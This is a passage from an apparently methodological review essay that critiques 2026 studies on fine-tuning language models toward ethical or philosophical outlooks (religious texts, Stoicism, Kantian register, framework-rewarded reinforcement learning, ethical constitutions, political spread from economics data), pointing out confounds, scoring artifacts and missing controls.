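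Six models also make 15 pairs, which gives 255 comparisons across the 17 prompts. A claim that one corpus leads to more talk of mercy and another to more talk of law therefore needs either a prediction made in advance or a correction for multiple tests.

Asking the same prompts at more temperatures adds answers but no new cases. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of a model's internal workings, describes collecting one answer to each of 17 prompts at each of six temperatures from 0 to 0.5. The summary measures stayed within similar ranges, but the researchers warn that one answer per setting can't show that temperature makes no difference. Even at temperature zero, which Madur used for three of the five models in the thinking-mode study, repeated calls gave somewhat different answers.

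The small number of training runs is a bigger problem. With five corpora, six models are enough for the original and one trained model per corpus, so a difference between two trained models could come from the random seed. Religious corpora also differ in register, translation and length, not just ethics. Of the five patterns described earlier, such a design can support a case-specific change, meaning that these models answered some of these prompts differently.

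Repeating the training is feasible even with a fairly large model. Christian Machine Intelligence's *RLCF ICMI-018 LoRA Adapters* contains 15 adapters for Qwen3.5-27B from a study that used reinforcement learning with three short Christian judging rubrics and five training seeds for each. Ten runs can be divided equally between two rubrics in 252 ways, so a comparison of two rubrics could give a one-sided p-value as small as 0.004. Such comparisons can't show the effect of Christian content in general, because every run used a Christian rubric. To measure that effect, a researcher would also need runs trained the same way with a secular rubric.

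### Stoic self-control without Stoic duties

In *StoicLLM*, Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, on 100, 200 or 300 preference pairs. The preferred answer in each pair was a passage from Seneca or Epictetus in a modern scholarly translation. Claude wrote a question that the passage could answer, and an untrained Llama or Qwen wrote the rejected answer.

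The experiments compared two training methods, ORPO and AlphaPO. ORPO combines ordinary training on the preferred answer with a penalty that shrinks as that answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. AlphaPO has a setting that controls how strongly the contrast between the two answers affects training.

For the test, they told every model to be a Stoic philosopher and asked it 100 open questions. Three judging models scored each answer three times on eight criteria, each from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 8 to 40:

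| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Stoic instruction only | 27.79 | 17.65 |
| ORPO, 300 pairs | 28.98 | 25.13 |
| AlphaPO, 300 pairs | 30.92 | 21.56 |
| Instruction and sample answers, no training | 32.24 | 26.11 |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score by at most 3.1 points and Llama's by 7.5. Sample answers in the prompt raised the scores by 4.5 and 8.5 points without any training, so both models could already write this way on request. Khan and colleagues see the advantage of fine-tuning as practical, because it leaves more of the prompt free for other things.

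Much of the gain could be a change of register. A translated letter of Seneca differs from a chatbot's answer in vocabulary, rhythm and layout as well as in doctrine, so the training favoured anything that made the text less like a chatbot's. Two of the eight criteria also score the Stoic voice directly. It would be much easier to separate register from reasoning if both answers in each pair were in plain modern prose and only one argued as a Stoic would.

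Khan and colleagues also report that scores rose steadily with the amount of data, with p-values below 0.001. But Qwen's ORPO scores dipped slightly, from 28.46 with 100 pairs to 28.37 with 200, before rising to 28.98 with 300. The p-values in their tables come from comparing each model with Qwen given sample answers, so they don't show whether more data raised scores.

Scores varied widely across the parts of Stoicism. Fine-tuned Qwen models often scored above 4.5 out of 5 for rational self-governance and for Stoic vocabulary. But every model scored below 2.20 on cosmopolitan social duty, the Stoic idea that people have duties to humanity as a whole. Sample answers raised Qwen's score on this criterion only from 1.78 to 1.82, and Llama's only from 1.40 to 1.59.

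The models had this failure before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning didn't cause it. It is still evidence against the claim that the fine-tuned models reason as Stoics about everything, because their answers leave out a large part of Stoic ethics.

Khan and colleagues attribute the gap to a limitation of small models, but they didn't test a large one. The questions may be a simpler explanation. Someone who asks how to stop dwelling on a mistake doesn't invite a discussion of duties to strangers, and a good Stoic answer might not mention them. A better test would use cases in which those duties should decide the verdict, such as whether to take in a family that has lost its home. (The newsletter experiment with Marcus Aurelius, another Stoic, looked mainly at internal features and can't fill this gap.)

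The answers showed little sign of converging. Judging from the confidence intervals, the standard deviation of Qwen's total scores fell from about 2.8 to 2.2 points after AlphaPO training with 300 pairs. Llama's fell from about 4.2 to 3.2 after ORPO training but rose to about 4.5 after AlphaPO. Qwen's spread could have narrowed because its scores on some criteria were near the maximum. The average scores would fit either a uniform shift towards Stoic self-control or a large rise on half the questions and none on the rest.

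### A register or a reasoning style?

The self-judged tournament of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues is harder to classify. They tracked 101 features of wording, grammar and layout, and compared the model's answers on its second pass through the training dilemmas with those on its first. Words of necessity such as "must" increased by about one standard deviation, and 86 per cent of the features changed in the same direction under all five ethical frameworks.

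It is reasonable to call this a reasoning style, because the change affects how the answers connect claims when defending a verdict, as well as which words they favour. On the first pass, answers tended to state a claim and justify it with "because", and to make concessions with "though" or "even if". On the second pass, they started from premises and concluded what someone must do.

Much of the change also appeared in two further training runs with altered methods. One of these used artificial dilemmas instead of dilemmas from novels and reproduced 69 per cent of the significant changes at nearly full strength. Most of the new register therefore seems to have come from the judge's preferences rather than from the nineteenth-century texts.

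Some of it carried over to new cases as well. The table compares the model before and after training, and the original model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt. All the figures are percentages:

| | Before | After | Before, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Advice that is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Siding with the narrator whichever side tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
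| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Fables matched to the right moral | 56.5 | 53.4 | – |

The same table also contains much of the evidence against a change in reasoning. If the model had learned a better way to reach verdicts, it should have sided with the narrator less often, but how often it did so hardly changed. Four examples in the prompt made the original model even more decisive than training did, so it didn't have to learn decisiveness. The trained model also wasn't more decisive on every task. When it had to pick the better of two arguments, reversing their order changed its choice in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

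Another objection is that the comparison of register used the dilemmas the model was training on, and that none of the 101 features records which considerations an answer relied on. The prompt assigned the ethical framework, so it largely determined those considerations anyway. Longer answers also account for most of the increase in words of necessity, which falls from 1.01 to 0.26 standard deviations when corrected for length.

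Under Kantian prompts, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. This is good evidence that the model didn't become a Kantian, although its use of "must" and "should" might have suggested that it had. It is weaker evidence about the model's arguments, because an argument can be Kantian without using Kantian terms. The lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer Kantian terms per answer, since answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words over the whole of training.

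De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues have fairly good evidence of a general change in how their model defends its verdicts, but almost no evidence of a change in how it reaches them. Their term "register" fits the data better than "reasoning style". Of the five patterns, a uniform shift is the closest match, but the shift is in register rather than rationales, and its direction is more uniform than its size.

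### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the decision

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to train the reasons directly. They took 680 dilemmas from an existing dataset, each with two possible actions and no clear right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing an action each time. An and Du then trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for choosing the action that fitted a framework and for reasoning in that framework's manner.

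The model was tested on dilemmas it hadn't trained on, with no instruction to follow any framework. Alignment with the utilitarian choices rose by 0.757 and with the deontological choices by 0.450, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These look like very large gains, but the scale exaggerates differences. Let s be the share of a framework's recommended actions that the model chooses. An and Du turn the three shares into an alignment score with a softmax:

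score for framework f = exp(s_f / τ) / sum of exp(s_g / τ) over all three frameworks

The constant τ, which is unrelated to the τ of the mixed models, controls how much a small lead affects the score. If τ were 1, the score could only range from 0.155 to 0.576, and neither gain would be possible, so τ must have been smaller. If τ were 0.1, a model that chose 80 per cent of the utilitarian actions and 70 per cent of each of the other two kinds would score 0.58 for utilitarianism. A model that matched all three equally would score 0.33.

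The score could also partly reflect a bias towards one verdict. In the test set, the first of the two actions was the utilitarian choice in 58.5 per cent of dilemmas, the deontological choice in 74.7 per cent and the virtuous choice in 71.5 per cent. For each framework, the second action was the choice in nearly all the remaining dilemmas.

A model that ignored the dilemma and always chose the second action would match the utilitarian choice less than half the time, but still more often than it would match the other two. With τ at 0.1, its utilitarian score would be 0.68, while a model that always chose the first action would score 0.10. Switching from always choosing the first action to always choosing the second would therefore raise the score by 0.58 without any moral reasoning.

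An and Du's model may not have done this, but the alignment score can't rule it out. The plain percentage of matching choices would be more informative, especially on dilemmas where the frameworks disagree. They often agree, with a correlation of 0.66 between the utilitarian choices and those of one of the other frameworks.

The alignment score counts only actions, so it provides no direct evidence that the model's reasons changed. The OLMo checkpoints showed that verdicts and reasons can also diverge during training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, citing An and Du, describe earlier reinforcement learning of this kind as limited to keyword heuristics and discrete rules. If the reward depended partly on keywords, the model could have increased it by using a framework's vocabulary.

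Testing on new dilemmas strengthens the design because memorised verdicts wouldn't help with them. But the new dilemmas come from the same dataset and have the same two-action format, so the model doesn't have to generalise very far. The gains are consistent with either a changed rule or a verdict bias. To tell these apart, An and Du could vary one feature of a dilemma at a time, such as the number of people harmed, and check whether the utilitarian model's choices depend on it more than they did before fine-tuning.

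### Spread beyond the training subject

Training a model on one kind of request can change the ethical views it professes well beyond those requests. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful, and that gave unsafe answers more than 90 per cent of the time in safety tests. They had a larger model revise answers to harmful requests under one of four written constitutions. One was based on consequentialism, one on deontology and one on virtue ethics, and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans.

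For each constitution, one broad model was fine-tuned on 500 revised answers to harmful requests of many kinds. Two narrow models were also fine-tuned, one on requests about harassment and one on requests about illegal acts. Each model also trained on 500 ordinary helpful answers.

All the narrow models became much safer, including on kinds of request left out of their training. Even the least improved model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. This is mainly a change in decisions. Helping someone build a bomb is wrong under nearly any ethical theory, so the result is weak evidence of which theory the models had learned.

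Del Pinal and colleagues used 360 statements about ethics, such as one about a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences, and asked each model whether it would say them. About half called for agreement and half for disagreement, so a model couldn't score well just by tending to agree.

The design is close to the comparison recommended in the previous section, in which two models train on the same verdicts with different justifications. All four constitutions start from the same requests and would usually lead to a refusal, so they differ mainly in their reasons and wording. Consequentialist training made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training had the opposite effect.

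To summarise the results, the researchers gave each model 1 to 4 points for how highly its own theory ranked among its four scores, and another 1 to 4 for how it ranked against the other models on that theory:

| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Random rankings would give 5 points on average, so the subordinate models did no better than chance by this measure. The researchers explain that the broad one hedged too much to agree clearly with anything. The 8 for virtue ethics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the original model already tended to agree with statements about virtue. The best evidence is therefore the contrast between the consequentialist and deontological models. Ranks don't show how large a difference is, and each condition had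 only one trained model, so repeated runs could change some of the rankings.

A model can also agree with a statement about ethics without reasoning by it. It could agree that rules matter more than outcomes and still tell Nadia to drive whoever would gain most from the lift. It may have learned to describe itself as a deontologist because the revised answers were written in terms of duties. Even so, memorised answers can't easily explain why the change spread from harassment requests to general statements about ethics. The data show that the models' stated outlook changed across subjects, but this result can't be matched to any of the five patterns until someone tests the models on cases.

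Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a similar spread without using ethical texts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on dry, academic answers to 200 economics questions, in right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions. A judging model scored the political lean of answers on other subjects, including criminal justice, medicine and the environment. The average score moved 0.19 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.17 to the left after left-leaning training.

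This experiment has unusually good comparisons. Training on opposite texts moved the answers in opposite directions, which a general effect of fine-tuning can't explain. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. A forced-choice version without a judging model gave the same pattern. Training on the balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right of the original.

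The shift became smaller when the researchers rewrote the economics answers in an ordinary chatbot tone without changing the content, so content was only part of the cause. They also trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. This raised the judging model's score for credulity on health questions by 0.49, whereas the same advice in a plain tone changed it by only 0.06. But the wellness version also raised the score on control questions by 0.27, so the judging model was probably responding to tone as well as credulity.

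*Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether safety training works better when the text reads like a creed and tells the model what it is. The strongest safety gains didn't depend on such language.

One of Graham's tests suggests that part of the political shift is simple word association. After right-leaning training, the model more often chose to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. Left-leaning training had the reverse effect. Neither choice seems to follow from an economic argument.

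Other results look more as if the model had adopted a character. A model trained on snobbish praise of classical music gave right-wing answers about transgender people but moved to the left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that it had picked up the persona of a music professor, who would hold a mix of left-wing and right-wing opinions. That may be right, but a persona can explain almost any mixture of shifts after the fact. A stronger test would have people predict the professor's opinions on twenty new subjects before anyone asks the model about them.

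Putting five examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but much less of it on other subjects. Graham and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies the spread to other subjects. Their fine-tuned models trained on 50 to 200 examples, though, so the amount of data could explain some of the difference. The shifts were also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of general data roughly halved GPT-4.1's leftward shift and left a significant rightward shift in only two of ten political categories.

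This is strong evidence that training on one subject can move a model's opinions on many others in the same direction, with exceptions like the music professor's. The slant of the new opinions is shared, but the size of the shift varies by subject. Graham and colleagues scored each opinion's lean and extremity, but not the considerations behind it. Splitting the change by the reasons given, as in the experiment with historical cosmology, would help show whether the new opinions come from one way of reasoning.

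### When only the form is learned

This kind of spread depends on the model and the data, and attempts to train useful habits of thought into very small models have failed. Besides the false gain in handling uncertainty described earlier, Sadasivan found a second one on a set of programming problems. The same model's score seemed to double after training, from 14.6 to 29.9 per cent, but the test had cut every answer off at 512 tokens. With 1,024 tokens allowed, the original model scored 36.0 per cent and the trained one 28.0.

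A later attempt trained Gemma 4 E2B on answers to questions about French cooking. Every answer was factually correct and had a warm opening, neat headings and a patient teaching manner. After training, the model's answers to 100 new questions covered 37.9 per cent of the required facts, down from 45.2 per cent.

Sadasivan's explanation also applies to most philosophical corpora. Every training answer had the same style but different facts, so training strengthened the style each time and each fact only rarely. A collection of sermons is similar, because the voice stays the same while the arguments change with the subject. Sadasivan acknowledges that the evidence doesn't isolate the internal cause, but a researcher can easily check for the risk by testing whether the fine-tuned model still notices the facts that should decide a case, such as whether Tom had any right to ask for Nadia's promise.

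Sadasivan also tried to change habits without training, by weakening selected parts of the models while they generated text. One of five attempts seemed promising, but it failed when repeated with another random seed. Another method used a model's activations to predict whether its answers were sound. It scored 0.683 on data like its training data and 0.516 on fresh prompts, where chance is 0.5. The largest model in these experiments had about 2.3 billion parameters, so the failures don't rule out that larger models can learn such habits.

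### The studies compared

The middle column gives the strongest claim each study's data support, which is sometimes weaker than what its researchers claim. The last column gives the test that would add the most evidence on whether fine-tuning changed the model's reasoning style.

| Study | Strongest claim supported | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| *Six Llamas* | Particular models trained on different religious texts differ on some of 17 prompts | Several training runs per corpus, and many more cases |
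| Khan and colleagues | Average rise in Stoic self-control and Stoic wording, but not in duties to others | Stoic arguments in plain prose, tested on cases where duties to others decide the verdict |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | General change in register, with more decisive verdicts on new cases | Scores for the considerations in each answer, with register removed |
| An and Du | Choices on unseen dilemmas move towards a chosen framework's, by a changed rule or a verdict bias | Separate scores for reasons, on dilemmas from another source that vary one feature at a time |
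| Del Pinal and colleagues | Narrow training on refusals changes which ethical statements a model endorses | New dilemmas on which the four constitutions recommend different actions |
| Graham and colleagues | Training on one subject moves opinions on many others, mostly in one direction | Scores for the reasons behind the opinions, with each persona's views predicted in advance |
| Sadasivan | Very small models copied the form of careful thinking without the ability | The same training and checks on larger models |
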